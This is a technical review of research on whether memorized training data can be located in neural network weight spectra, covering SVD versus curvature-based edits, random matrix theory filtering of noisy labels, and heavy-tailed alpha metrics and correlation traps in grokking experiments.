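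The two orderings differ more in the unedited models. Sorting by singular value, unlike sorting by curvature, didn't put the activation ratios in order. In the last layer of the 7B model, the top 10% of singular directions responded 26% *more* strongly to memorized text, which is the opposite of what an SVD edit relies on. Singular directions also separated the two kinds of text around layer 20, but only in the gate projection. That is close to the matrix that the best SVD edit changes, so the tuning may have found the one place where the size of the singular values happens to be related to memorization.

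The vision transformer doesn't fit this explanation. Its singular directions didn't clearly separate clean from mislabeled pictures, yet the SVD edit removed nearly all the memorized random labels. Perhaps recognizing an object depends on a few strong directions, while overriding that recognition with a random label takes many weak ones. Deleting 95% of the directions would then disrupt memorized labels before object recognition, even if no single direction responded more to mislabeled pictures.

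### Why the directions might line up

Merullo and colleagues suggest a reason for the similar results, though they say they didn't test it directly. The eigenvectors of the activation matrix $A$ are the (uncentered) principal components of a layer's inputs. The right singular vectors $v_k$ are the input patterns that the weight matrix responds to. If the weight matrix is most sensitive to the patterns that are strongest in its inputs, the two sets of vectors will match.

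The arithmetic of training gives some reason to expect it. Suppose that plain gradient descent trains a weight matrix with step size $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda_w$, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. One training step is

$$W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda_w)\,W_t - \eta\, g_t a_t^\top,$$

where $a_t$ and $g_t$ are the input activation and output gradient at step $t$. After $T$ steps,

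$$W_T = (1-\eta\lambda_w)^T\, W_0 \;-\; \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta\lambda_w)^{T-1-t}\, g_t a_t^\top.$$

The first term is what remains of the random starting weights $W_0$. With $\eta\lambda_w = 0.0001$ and 50,000 steps, less than 1% of it survives. The second term consists entirely of outer products with past inputs, so the matrix can respond only to patterns that have occurred in its inputs. Strong and frequent patterns contribute more to the sum. (Language models usually train with methods that rescale the gradient, so the formula describes them only roughly.)

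But contributions from a frequent pattern can cancel if the gradients point in different directions. Training may also weaken the matrix's response to a frequent pattern that carries no useful information. In either case, the matrix would have a small singular value along a strong input pattern.

The two edits would delete exactly the same pieces only if the right singular vectors were eigenvectors of $A$, the left singular vectors were eigenvectors of the gradient matrix $G$, and the large singular values lay along the directions of high curvature. Merullo and colleagues' explanation concerns only the inputs. Ranking the singular vectors by their estimated curvature, $(u_k^\top G u_k)(v_k^\top A v_k)$, instead of by singular value would show whether the K-FAC edit's advantage comes from its directions or from its ordering.

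### Measuring the overlap

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared singular vectors with layer inputs in three language models: BERT, an older model that predicts missing words; Pythia-410m, a small model with public checkpoints from throughout its training; and Llama 3.1 8B. For each right singular vector $v_k$, they found its best match among the eigenvectors $f_j$ of the covariance matrix of the inputs:

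$$O_k = \max_j\,(v_k\cdot f_j).$$

In BERT, whose activations have 768 entries, the best overlap for a random vector would be about 0.12. In the up projection of block 10, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values, which is well above chance. The match is still far from exact, since vectors with an overlap of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart.

The high overlaps occurred mainly for singular values outside the Marchenko–Pastur bulk, the range expected of a purely random matrix, and overlap dropped sharply inside it. The attention input matrices (query, key and value) had large singular values outside the bulk, with high overlap, in both Pythia and Llama. The singular values of the attention output matrix were mostly within the bulk, and its overlap was low.

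This supports the idea that the singular vectors with the largest singular values line up with the inputs. However, $O_k$ records only the best match, not where the matching eigenvector ranks, so larger singular values need not correspond to stronger input patterns. Staats and colleagues also subtract the mean activation and don't compare the output sides of the matrices.

In his master's thesis, *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, Haink (2023) tested the connection to curvature more directly. He trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and calculated eigenvectors of a layer's Hessian without the K-FAC approximation. He then flattened each singular component $u_kv_k^\top$ into a vector and measured its overlap with each Hessian eigenvector, so the comparison covers the input and output sides together.

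The components with singular values above the random bulk overlapped mostly with the eigenvectors of highest curvature, while those inside the bulk overlapped more with flatter eigenvectors. The pattern was clearer in networks trained with weight decay, and it also appeared in a convolutional layer. So in these networks, ordering by singular value agrees at least roughly with ordering by curvature.

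The SVD still provides far fewer directions than the Hessian. Haink's main example was a layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs, which has 8,192 weights and therefore 8,192 Hessian eigenvectors, but only 64 singular components. Each component can mix many Hessian eigenvectors with different curvatures, and an SVD edit has to keep or delete the whole mixture.

The thesis also contains a result that complicates the link between flat directions and memorization. Haink rebuilt the layer from its Hessian eigenvectors, starting with the steepest, and about the top 20% were enough to recover the network's full accuracy on both the training and the test pictures. That accuracy was 100% on the training pictures but only about 44% on the test pictures, so the network must have memorized a great deal, and the steepest directions were enough to preserve it. One likely reason is that Haink computed the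 Hessian on the training data, so memorized pictures were a large part of the sample. Bernstein and colleagues found that including such pictures weakens the separation.

In both versions of the network, the layer's weights also had their largest coefficients somewhere between the 500th and 2,000th eigenvector, not along the steepest directions. Haink could keep only the directions with large coefficients without losing accuracy. This fits the estimated-loss formula, which includes the size of a coefficient as well as the curvature.

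### When small singular values matter

The overlap at the lower end of BERT's singular values is a problem for the SVD edit, because the edit deletes these values first. Staats and colleagues found the same overlap in Pythia's up and down projections and in Llama's gate and up projections. OLMo 2's MLP blocks have the same gated design as Llama's, but nobody seems to have published these overlaps for OLMo 2.

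Small singular values can carry learned information because MLP projections aren't square. For a random matrix with dimensions $m < n$, the singular values lie between

$$s\left(1-\sqrt{m/n}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad s\left(1+\sqrt{m/n}\right),$$

where $s$ sets the overall scale. A projection in OLMo 2 7B would start out with values from about $0.39s$ to $1.61s$. A trained value of $0.1s$ is well below this range, so training may have deliberately weakened that response. In a square random matrix, the values go almost to zero from the start, and a small one means little.

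An SVD edit deletes a weakened response even if its input pattern is strong enough for the response to matter. K-FAC accounts for the strength of the input.

Staats and colleagues split the singular values of Pythia's weight matrices into ten equal groups by size, then removed one group at a time from every matrix of a given type. Removing the largest tenth always raised perplexity considerably. In the up and down projections, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a middle group. This may be why Merullo and colleagues' best SVD edit barely changes those projections. However, the edit deletes half the values in the gate projection, where Llama also showed overlap at the lower end.

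After 1,000 training steps, Pythia's singular vectors with the largest singular values already resembled its inputs. In the up and down projections, the vectors with small singular values came to overlap with the inputs only in the later part of the 143,000 steps. Staats and colleagues suggest that the model learns more sophisticated concepts then. It might equally be learning rare facts or memorizing text, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

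They also removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values either before or after fine-tuning, which here meant training the model further on a set of yes/no questions. Accuracy stayed within the variation among five training runs when they removed the values before fine-tuning, but fell sharply when they removed them afterward. They conclude that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. This would explain why LASER, which removes small singular values without further training, can improve some answers.

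But the order of the steps also determines whether the model can recover, because a model edited before fine-tuning has all of fine-tuning to repair the damage, while a model edited afterward gets no further training. Training the latter model a little more after the edit could separate the two explanations. The Pythia results also show that small singular values can matter without any fine-tuning.

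Measurements of fine-tuned models don't support the conclusion either. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed singular values by no more than 0.005, that the changes weren't concentrated among the largest or smallest values, and that restoring the original values had almost no effect on performance. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning mainly increased the largest values. Neither result rules out that fine-tuning rotates the singular *vectors* for small values. Staats and colleagues also warn that removing small singular values could erase a model's alignment (its training to behave as intended), but their test with yes/no questions is weak evidence for this. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) similarly urges caution about using weight statistics to judge how deep alignment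 goes.

Removing part of a layer's weights can hurt accuracy even when those weights are random. Staats and colleagues trained two versions of a small image classifier, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The normal version reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers. The normal network still reached 50%, but the frozen one fell to chance because its later layers had learned to rely on the exact random weights in the frozen layers.

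Recitation may also stop because deleting part of layer 21 disturbs the input to a later layer that stores the passage. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, found a similar dependence on ordinary-looking weights in the attention layers of Mistral-7B. Removing the outlying singular values reduced the model to near-chance performance on three benchmarks, while removing the same number from the random-looking bulk did less but still noticeable damage.

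### Weight decay makes the separation sharper

The training formula suggests that weight decay should affect how well the two orderings agree. Without it, the trained weights still include the random initial weights in full, whose singular vectors are unrelated to the data.

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, followed singular values during training in networks for images, speech and text. They summarize a matrix by its effective rank, which measures how evenly its total is spread over the singular values:

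$$\mathrm{EffRank}(W) = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 1.39. Values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.94, and a single nonzero value gives 0. Multiplying every singular value by the same number doesn't change the effective rank, but weight decay can still lower it because the gradients keep renewing some directions while the others fade.

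Yunis and colleagues found that the large singular values grew faster than the small ones, which lowered the effective rank, and that weight decay strengthened this effect. In a small transformer learning modular addition from 30% of the possible problems, strong weight decay produced "grokking", in which the network first fit its training examples and only much later became good at new ones. The improvement came exactly when the effective rank dropped. Without weight decay, the network didn't improve on new problems and its effective rank didn't drop. With 90% of the problems, the network generalized and reached a low effective rank even without weight decay.

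They also found that networks trained on random labels had much higher rank than networks trained on true ones. This suggests that memorizing many unrelated examples takes many directions. But the comparison is between separate networks, so it doesn't show that the small singular values of a single network hold its memorized examples. The 2024 abstract claims to distinguish "memorizing networks from generalizing ones". The revised version in Yunis's 2026 doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, claims only to distinguish training on random labels from training on true ones, which is closer to what the experiment measured.

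*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) went further by changing the rank and observing the effect. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same percentage, so it never makes one exactly zero. Spectral weight decay penalizes the sum of the singular values, which subtracts the same amount from each, so small ones can reach zero. It reduced the memorization of wrong labels in small networks trained on handwritten digits and in BERT models fine-tuned on four text datasets. This shows that limiting rank during training can limit memorization, but not whether a network trained without the limit keeps its memorized labels in the smallest singular values.

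In Merullo and colleagues' vision transformers, the singular directions also separated memorized from clean pictures somewhat better as weight decay increased, but much less sharply than the curvature directions did in the same network.

If weight decay made the singular vectors match the curvature directions completely, in the same order, both should have shown the same separation. The remaining gap suggests they match only partly, even in heavily regularized networks. Merullo and colleagues report no such experiment with language models, so it isn't known whether different amounts of weight decay could explain why the SVD edit works nearly as well as K-FAC in some models but not in others.

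## What can random matrix theory say about where memorized labels are stored?

Before training, a weight matrix is a table of random numbers. Random matrix theory predicts the singular values and singular vectors of such a table, so any departure from the prediction in a trained matrix must come from training. If memorized labels caused a recognizable departure, someone could find where they are stored from the weights alone, without knowing which pictures were mislabeled.

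Researchers have used random matrix theory to filter out some of the damage from wrong labels in small image classifiers. But these networks seem to store the wrong labels in a part of the weight matrix that looks random, which limits what the theory can detect.

### What an untrained matrix looks like

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Martin and Mahoney describe random matrix theory as a kind of central limit theorem for matrices. Under the ordinary theorem, the sum of many independent random numbers follows a bell curve, almost regardless of where the numbers came from. Similarly, the singular values of a large random matrix follow a fixed distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law.

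Take a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, where $n \ge m$, and let $q = m/n$. If the entries are independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2/n$, the density of the singular values $\nu$ in a very large matrix is

$$P(\nu) = \frac{\sqrt{(\nu_+^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_-^2)}}{\pi q s^2\,\nu}, \qquad \nu_\pm = s\,(1\pm\sqrt{q}),$$

between the edges $\nu_-$ and $\nu_+$, and zero outside them.

*Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022) applied this law to networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first layer of its main network turns the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into 1,024. The initial weights have a variance of $2/(3072+1024) = 1/2048$, so $s^2 = 3072/2048 = 1.5$ and $q = 1/3$. The singular values should therefore start between 0.52 and 1.93. After training, most still fitted a Marchenko–Pastur curve, whose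 upper edge was near 2.

A second test checks whether the singular vectors look random. In a random unit vector with $m$ entries, the entries follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$, called the Porter–Thomas distribution. For 1,024 entries, the standard deviation is 0.031, so an entry of 0.2 is extremely unlikely. Staats and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of a vector's entries and that of the bell curve. They converted the gap to a p-value by comparing it with the gaps for 50,000 simulated random unit vectors. Random vectors have an average p-value of 0.5, and a low p-value means that the vector doesn't look random.

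In the network trained on correct labels, the p-values fell below the random range for singular values above about 2.3. About 146 of the 1,024 singular values (14.3%) were above this threshold. The two tests therefore give roughly the same boundary between random and learned directions.

The vectors below the boundary looked slightly too random, with p-values often above the expected range. Staats and colleagues attribute this to singular vectors having to be perpendicular. The entries of the learned vectors have averages well away from zero, which forces the averages of the remaining vectors closer to zero than they would be by chance. Adding ten non-random directions to a purely random matrix raised the average p-value from 0.5 to 0.71. So even a vector that passes the test may have changed during training.

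### Where the shuffled labels went

To look for memorized labels, Staats and colleagues shuffled a percentage of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained two kinds of network, a fully connected network with three hidden layers and a small convolutional network. Both learned every training label, including the wrong ones. The researchers then set a layer's singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and measured the accuracy after each step.

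With clean labels, only the largest singular values mattered. With shuffled labels, training accuracy fell much earlier as singular values were removed. The difference was greatest in the second convolutional layer, where accuracy dropped sharply once about 30% of the singular values were removed if all the labels were random, compared with about 90% if the labels were clean. Judging by the listed layer sizes, this layer has 300 singular values, so the network trained on clean labels needed only about 30 of them, while the one trained on random labels needed about 210.

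Staats and colleagues conclude that the largest singular values encode the rule, the intermediate ones encode the wrong labels, and the smallest encode nothing. (The same researchers later found that small singular values do matter in transformers.)

The comparison between clean and fully random labels has the same weakness as the one by Yunis and colleagues, because it uses separate networks. Networks trained on a mixture of right and wrong labels provide better evidence. If removing intermediate singular values makes such a network more accurate on new pictures, those values must have contributed more to fitting the wrong labels than to applying the rule.

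The vectors for these intermediate values pass the Porter–Thomas test. Shuffling 40% of the labels barely changed the p-values for the largest singular values, and even fully random labels raised them only somewhat. So the test can detect that training changed a direction, but not whether the change reflects a learned rule or memorized labels.

### Level repulsion and the correction for it

Random weights also push the large singular values upward. Physicists call this level repulsion, because a system's energy levels move apart when something couples them. For example, a symmetric matrix with 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has eigenvalues 3 and 2. If the off-diagonal entries are 0.5 instead, the eigenvalues move apart to about 3.21 and 1.79.

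To correct for the shift, Staats and colleagues model the trained matrix as

$$W = W_0 + W_{\text{noise}},$$

where $W_0$ contains a few learned directions and $W_{\text{noise}}$ is random. Suppose $W_0$ turns the unit vector $v$ into $\nu_0 u$. The noise adds a random vector of length about $s$, which is nearly perpendicular to $u$, so the squared length of $Wv$ is about $\nu_0^2 + s^2$. The largest singular value is the most that a matrix can stretch any unit vector, so it must be at least this large. Turning $v$ slightly toward directions that the noise happens to stretch increases it further. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, derive the full result for large matrices:

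$$\nu^2 = \frac{(\nu_0^2+s^2)(\nu_0^2+q s^2)}{\nu_0^2}.$$

In the example layer, a learned singular value of 10 becomes 10.10, while a value of 2 becomes 2.49. The weaker learned directions are therefore the ones that look most exaggerated. Solving the equation for $\nu_0$ reverses the shift:

$$\nu_0^2 = \tfrac12\left[\nu^2-(1+q)s^2+\sqrt{\big(\nu^2-(1+q)s^2\big)^2-4q s^4}\,\right].$$

Staats and colleagues print the formula without the factor of ½. This must be a misprint, because without that factor, large singular values would grow instead of shrinking.

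### Filtering out wrong labels

The filter ranks the singular values by size, shifts those above the Marchenko–Pastur edge downward, and then deletes values starting from the lowest rank. A shifted value keeps its original rank even if it ends up below the edge.

With 40% of the labels shuffled, deleting about 90% of the singular values raised test accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points. The unfiltered network scored 40.6% and one trained on clean labels scored 57.0%, so deletion alone recovered at most about 15% of the lost accuracy. Adding the shift raised accuracy further. In a larger experiment with ten random starts per noise level, the full filter raised accuracy by about 1% on average when 20% of the labels were wrong and by several percent at higher noise levels. The largest gain Staats and colleagues report is 6%.

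Some of this benefit depends on trustworthy labels. The researchers chose how much to delete from each layer by checking accuracy on 2,000 separate pictures, whose labels they apparently hadn't shuffled. Someone with a noisy dataset would also need a small clean one. Filtering the first two layers of VGG19, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, raised accuracy by 0.3% on the pictures used for tuning but didn't raise it on the test pictures.

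Filtering's most important failure came with longer training. Staats and colleagues trained a second set of fully connected networks for 500 epochs instead of 100, with a lower initial learning rate, so training continued long after the networks had learned every label. Filtering didn't improve these networks at any noise level, and their test accuracy began to fall after fewer deletions. The researchers think the rule and the wrong labels had mixed in the spectrum, so no boundary remained between them.

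Before filtering, both sets of networks had learned all the training labels and had similar test accuracy. With 40% noise, the longer training lowered it only from 40.6% to 38.8%. Where memorized labels sit in the spectrum must therefore depend on how the network is trained, not only on whether it has memorized them. The experiment changed both the length of training and the learning rate, so it can't show which one caused the mixing. Language models are usually trained on most of their text far fewer than 500 times, so they may be less prone to this mixing.

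The SVD edit by Merullo and colleagues worked better, recovering most of the true labels in their vision transformer. They trained their network with weight decay, which Staats and colleagues mention only for the convolutional network. Weight decay might explain part of the difference in results, although the networks and datasets also differ.

### Can the random edge serve as a threshold?

A simpler method would delete every singular value below the Marchenko–Pastur edge, without tuning on extra pictures. *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory* (Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues, 2023) does this gradually during training. Every few epochs, its algorithm fits the Marchenko–Pastur law to each weight matrix and, if the fit is good enough, deletes some of the singular values below the edge before training continues. In the experiments with MNIST, a set of handwritten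 digits, the share of these values it deleted rose steadily from zero at the start to 100% by epoch 30.

Pruning raised accuracy on new digits from between 70% and 85% to about 98.5% and left the networks with 43% to 49% fewer weights. But the unpruned networks were unusually poor. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices based on Random Matrix Theory* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) reports 98.4% on the same digits with an ordinary fully connected network and no pruning. Pruning also raised accuracy on the *training* pictures, so it seems to have helped networks that were stuck, which is how Berlyand and colleagues explain the gain. The result is therefore weak evidence about memorization. Pruning slightly lowered test accuracy in their convolutional networks, which trained well without it.

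Their method assumes that the random part of a weight matrix contains nothing useful, but they found it important to keep some singular values below the edge, because deleting all of them could leave a network unable to learn.

Nishikawa and colleagues compared the two common ways to estimate the noise scale $s$, which is needed to find the edge. The estimates can disagree. In the first layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, one estimate put 226 singular values above the edge and the other put 260. The disagreement had little practical effect, since a convolutional network with all its layers pruned scored 76.3% on CIFAR-10 with either estimate.

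But removing the values below the edge was not always harmless. Deleting every singular value in the random range lowered one digit classifier's accuracy from above 98% to 94.2%, more than tripling its errors. This appears to be the version trained on batches of 256 pictures, which had fewer singular values above the edge than a version trained on batches of 64. The labels were clean, so the lost information can't have been memorized noise. Either the random range contained part of the rule, or later layers had come to depend on the exact random weights.

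Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026) make a weaker claim for the threshold in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*. They call the split into signal and noise a modeling device and don't claim that every direction below the edge is noise. They show two matrices from the same vision transformer. In one, 99.73% of the singular values lie in the random bulk and the Marchenko-Pastur fit is close, while in the other only 73% do and the fit is poor.

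They compared three ways of setting weights in this network to zero (pruning), each followed by brief further training. The unpruned network scored 85.1% on ImageNet.

| Method | Half the weights removed | 70% of the weights removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the smallest weights | 81.7% | 67.4% |
| Use the random edge directly | 82.6% | 71.5% |
| Use the edge to set each layer's share, then restore useful weights | 83.3% | 77.9% |

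The edge gives better results than weight size alone, so it contains some information about what can be removed from a layer. It works best as a guide to how much to remove from each layer. To choose which weights to remove, the best method first removes too many and then checks which ones need to be restored.

### How a memory can look random

A direction that passes these tests can still store something. The Porter–Thomas test depends only on the distribution of a vector's entries, not their order. Shuffling the 1,024 entries of a learned singular vector would not change the test result, even though the vector would then respond to a different pattern. Any stored pattern will pass if its entries happen to follow a bell curve.

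Singular values can also fail to reveal a memory, even a strong one. In the example layer, suppose training stores one wrong label by adding $0.9\,uv^\top$ to the random weights, where $u$ is the input pattern of the mislabeled picture, scaled to length one, and $v$ is a pattern of hidden units that later layers map to "truck". The picture then produces a response of 0.9 along $v$, plus a random contribution of about $1/\sqrt{2048} = 0.022$ from the other weights, so for this picture the memory is about 40 times as strong as the noise.

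But the spectrum would show almost no trace of it. According to Forner and colleagues, a learned direction produces a separate singular value only if its strength is at least

$$\nu_0 = s\,q^{1/4},$$

which is 0.93 in this layer. Below that, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the random range. The singular vectors don't reveal the memory either, because in a large matrix none of them lines up with $u$ or $v$. The memory is spread thinly over many random-looking directions, probably with more of it toward the upper edge. This could be why Staats and colleagues found wrong labels in intermediate singular values with random-looking vectors, though they didn't test this explanation.

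Berlyand and colleagues prove theorems about when removing the random part of a matrix is safe, but these don't rule out such memories. They rely on a wide random matrix having little effect on any *fixed* input, meaning one that is independent of the matrix. New pictures roughly satisfy this condition, but training pictures may not, because training adjusted the weights in response to them.

Detection becomes harder still when a network has memorized many labels. With 40% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels shuffled, the network must memorize 20,000 of them, except for the few that match the true label by chance. Its first layer has only 1,024 singular directions, so the memorized labels can't each have their own. Forner and colleagues show that the signal strength needed for detection rises steeply once learned signals take up a fixed share of the directions. If 1% of the directions in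 the example layer held equally strong signals, the threshold would rise from 0.93 to about 1.1 by their approximation. The bulk also stops following the Marchenko–Pastur law, so fitting the law to it gives a misleading noise scale.

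## Do heavy-tailed spectra and outlier eigenvalues signal memorization?

Small image classifiers seem to store wrong labels in singular directions that look random. In their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization, Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney instead judge how well a layer is trained by how its largest eigenvalues are spread out. In later work, Martin treats some of the very largest eigenvalues as a sign of overfitting.

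The two views conflict less than they seem to, because in the main experiments behind the second, networks memorize all their training data without producing unusual outliers. The outliers appear much later, when a network that had learned a general rule starts to lose it.

### The tail exponent α

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney sort layers into "5+1" phases using the eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$, where $W$ is a layer's weight matrix and $N$ is its number of rows. These eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $W$ divided by $N$. In the first phase, they fit the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices. Over the next three phases, some eigenvalues move past the law's upper edge, then separate outliers form, and then the random bulk starts to break down. In the fifth, heavy-tailed phase, the eigenvalues thin out gradually over a wide range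 and the law hardly fits. The extra phase is rank collapse, in which many eigenvalues fall to about zero.

Martin and Mahoney produced all these phases in one small network by changing only the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. Larger batches left the layers closer to random. In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), a layer trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 1,000 pictures still had a random-looking spectrum.

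In a heavy-tailed layer, the density of the large eigenvalues $\lambda$ roughly follows a power law,

$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}.$$

The tail exponent α measures how quickly eigenvalues become rarer as they get larger, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is 4, one tail eigenvalue in 1,000 is more than ten times the value where the tail starts, compared with one in ten when α is 2.

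WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that Martin develops, estimates α by maximum likelihood. The standard formula is

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the start of the tail and $n$ is the number of eigenvalues from there up. The tool chooses the starting point that brings the fitted curve closest to the data. This choice matters a lot. Suppose a layer's largest eigenvalues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting the tail at 1 gives an α of 1.96, starting at 2 gives 2.44, and starting at 4 gives 3.89. Real layers have more eigenvalues, so their estimates are steadier, but a tail that starts too late still makes α too large.

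Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, interpret the values as follows:

| α of a layer | Interpretation |
| --- | --- |
| Above about 5 or 6 | Close to random, has learned little |
| Between 2 and about 5 or 6 | Well trained, usually generalizes better |
| 2 | Ideal |
| Below 2 | Overfit to the training data |

The upper boundary is loose because it depends on the shape of the matrix, but they call the lower one a hard cutoff. The justification for this cutoff comes from SETOL, the "semi-empirical theory of learning" that Martin and Christopher Hinrichs published in 2025. As Prakash and Martin summarize it, the theory borrows from statistical physics and assumes that each layer reaches a kind of thermal equilibrium when the network generalizes best. A smaller α then means that the layer contributes more to generalization, until α reaches 2. In the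 theory, this value corresponds to a boundary between two phases of matter, and overfitting occurs below it.

The value 2 is also special mathematically, because a power law with an exponent below 2 has an infinite average, so a few eigenvalues in a large layer can make up most of the total. The layer's output then depends mainly on a few directions. The layer could therefore be overfitting, but a network that has learned a simple rule might also need only a few directions.

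The theory's supporters have reported that a smaller α correlates with better performance across many trained networks. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) prefaces the practical benefits of this claim with "If true", and adds that a spectrum can be heavy-tailed either because training arranged ordinary weights into strong patterns or because it produced a few extremely large weights. The value of α alone can't distinguish between these causes.

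α also can't show what a layer has stored, because it depends only on the layer's singular values. Replacing all the singular vectors with random ones would ruin the network but leave α unchanged. For the same reason, α can indicate that a layer is overfit but can't identify a direction to delete.

### Correlation traps

Shuffling a matrix's entries can show whether its large eigenvalues come from how the weights are arranged or from the weights themselves, because it destroys the arrangement but keeps the weights. If the large eigenvalues came from the arrangement, they disappear and the shuffled matrix follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. An eigenvalue that still lies well above the range this law predicts is called a correlation trap, a misleading name because shuffling has already removed the correlations.

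Prakash and Martin prove that a single large weight is enough to cause one. In a matrix with $N$ columns and $M$ rows, whose other entries have standard deviation $s$, a weight $w$ produces a trap if

$$|w| > s\,(\sqrt{N}+\sqrt{M}).$$

The first layer of their main network has 784 inputs and 200 outputs. Its stated starting values imply a standard deviation of about 0.165, so a weight larger than about 7 would be enough. After the network's test accuracy had collapsed, this layer contained a weight of about −14.8. (The other weights may also have spread out by then, which would raise the threshold.)

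Shuffling also preserves a shift in the average weight. In the same layer, an average of 0.02 instead of zero would produce a trap even if no single weight stood out. A trap therefore indicates unusual weight values, which could have causes other than memorization.

### A late collapse on handwritten digits

Prakash and Martin trained a network with two hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit, without weight decay. They ran 10 million training steps with 200 images per step, so each image appeared about two million times.

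The network fitted all its training pictures within about 100,000 steps, while its accuracy on new digits was still low. Test accuracy then rose and peaked at around a million steps. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and researchers had usually stopped training at that point. With further training, test accuracy fell to about 50% while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this late collapse "anti-grokking".

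| Measure | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps | 10 million steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| α, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| α, average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At both 100,000 and 10 million steps, the network had perfect training accuracy but did much worse on new digits than at its peak. The weights clearly distinguish these two states. Other measures, including the overall size of the weights and the share of inactive neurons, did not separate all three stages. The traps also appeared in a run with differently scaled weights, where test accuracy rose from 49% to 89% and then fell to 62%.

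Prakash and Martin overstate some of their results. They write in the abstract that test accuracy collapses "back to chance", but chance is 10% for ten digits. They also say that the average α is about 2 at peak accuracy, as the theory predicts, but their table gives 2.9. They explain that α reached 2 in this network only later, after traps had formed and accuracy had started to fall.

It is also unclear whether α gives an early warning. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025), a workshop paper on the same experiment, claimed that α alone could distinguish all three stages and that α fell below 2 before the collapse. The 2026 paper treats α as secondary to the traps and reports that α fell below 2 just after accuracy dropped, though elsewhere it still describes α as an early warning.

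Adding a little weight decay reduced the traps in the first layer to two and left one in the second, while test accuracy fell only slightly from its peak. A network can evidently have traps in both layers and still generalize almost as well as it did at its peak.

### Modular addition goes the other way

The second experiment used a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. Training accuracy was 100% in all three stages, while average test accuracy rose from 40% to 97% and then fell to 68%. As on digits, traps appeared only in the third stage. The layers then averaged about five each.

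But α moved differently. It averaged 4.10 before the network generalized, 2.02 at its best and 3.89 after the decline. The first and last values are close enough that α could hardly tell the two stages apart. And when the network was at its best, four of its eight weight matrices had an α below 2, the supposed sign of overfitting. After the decline, none did. (The paper's text says that some layers fell below 2 at that stage, but its table shows a minimum of 3.17.)

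Prakash and Martin respond that all of this network's layers are overfit in every stage and that traps distort the estimates of α. Both claims may be true, but they make the cutoff hard to test. If α can be below 2 when test accuracy is 97%, and near 4 either when the network has not learned a rule or when it is losing one, then interpreting α requires already knowing how well the network generalizes.

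The network represents numbers largely as waves, and the same six frequencies were the strongest at every stage. At peak accuracy, they held 89% of the energy in the matrix that encodes the input numbers. After the decline, they held only 12%, and the rest was spread over other frequencies. This suggests that accuracy fell because these other frequencies interfered with the rule, which was still detectable. Prakash and Martin call this "catastrophic forgetting", which fits better than memorization because the network had fitted every training example long before the decline.

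### Do the traps contain memorized digits?

Prakash and Martin drew the largest singular vector of the digit network's first layer as a picture. Early in training it looked like noise, and at peak accuracy like a blurred ring. After the collapse it had sharper strokes and resembled an 8. Some neurons' weights looked like digits too. They conclude that the network had memorized particular training examples in the traps.

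A digit-like pattern is weak evidence of memorization because it wasn't matched to any one training picture, and a general detector for 8s might look much the same. The pattern also comes from the original matrix, while the trap is an eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix, so the link between them is indirect.

In a follow-up from May, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) give a different account of what the network was doing. They scrambled the pixels of each test picture, which destroys its shape but keeps its overall brightness. The collapsed network assigned most of these pictures to a few digits, above all 5. It also answered 5 almost every time when given random noise with the same average and variance as MNIST pictures. Prakash and Martin infer that it was relying on the overall strength of the input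 instead of the shape of the digit, which is a bad rule but not a memory of a particular picture.

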